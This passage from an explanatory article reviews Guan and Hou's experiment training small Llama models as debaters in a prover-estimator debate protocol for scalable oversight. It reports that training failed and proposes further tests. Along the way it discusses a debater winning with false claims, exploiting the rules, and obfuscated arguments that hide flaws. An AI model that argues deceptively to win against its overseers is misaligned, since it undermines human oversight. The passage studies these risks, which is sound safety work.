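Both players start as copies of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a language model with only about a billion parameters. After every round of debates, Bob moves his probabilities closer to the checker's verdicts. Alice updates after every fifth round, using rewards for exposing Bob's errors and reaching correct answers. Training lasts at most 100 rounds, so Alice gets at most 20 updates.

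Bob's accuracy fluctuated around 60% without a clear upward trend, and Alice's average reward stayed mostly below zero. Guan and Hou also measured how far Alice's behaviour had moved from the original model's and found almost no change. They conclude that an untrained copy of Alice would probably have behaved much the same. Alice failed to learn rather than settling into a bad equilibrium, so the experiment doesn't show how she would have behaved if training had succeeded.

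A sample debate from a later run with a three-billion-parameter model supports this reading. Alice's sub-claims had little to do with the claims they were supposed to explain, and Bob gave probabilities near 50% at every level. Always saying 50% is uninformative, but it is the safe choice for a player who knows nothing rather than a clever way to exploit the rules.

The experiment also departs from the theoretical protocol:

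- The guarantee for an honest Alice requires a stable argument. Nothing in the training rewarded her for sub-claims that supported the original claim, let alone in a stable way.
- In the theory, Alice wins by catching Bob's new estimates contradicting his earlier ones, and human judgment enters only at the lowest level. Guan and Hou trained Bob directly on verdicts about sub-claims. This should have made his task easier, so his lack of progress suggests that the small model was out of its depth or that the verdicts were too noisy.
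- The theory assumes that Bob responds nearly optimally to Alice. He got five updates for each of hers, which goes in the right direction, but his estimates never became reliable.

Guan and Hou say that their results don't refute the protocol, but they argue that the failure is structural rather than a matter of scale, because the incentives in the theory don't automatically give a learning system something it can learn from. Their best evidence is that models with three and eight billion parameters also made no clear progress. However, the eight-billion-parameter run took four days and covered only 120 rounds, so it tested a larger model with almost as little training. They also describe two baselines, direct answers and ordinary debate, but report no accuracy for either, so it is unclear whether the estimator caused the trouble or these models would have failed at any kind of debate.

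The structural argument still partly holds. Alice can learn to exploit Bob's errors only if her sub-claims make sense, and Bob can learn to make good estimates only if the sub-claims and verdicts are clear enough. If both start badly, neither gives the other a useful signal. The theorem doesn't rule this out, since it applies to players who already respond well to each other. The solver and critic in the mathematics experiment had an easier start, because the solver could already answer many of the problems and the judge could already recognise many right answers.

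Guan and Hou propose first making sure that the checker is consistent, then collecting sensible sub-claims from a model without training it, then training Bob on those until his estimates are reliable, and only then training both players together. If Alice then learned to win with false claims against a well-calibrated Bob, that would be evidence against the protocol itself. Testing obfuscated arguments, the problem the protocol is meant to solve, would also require deep trees with hidden flaws. Guan and Hou's debates were shallow and included no such test.
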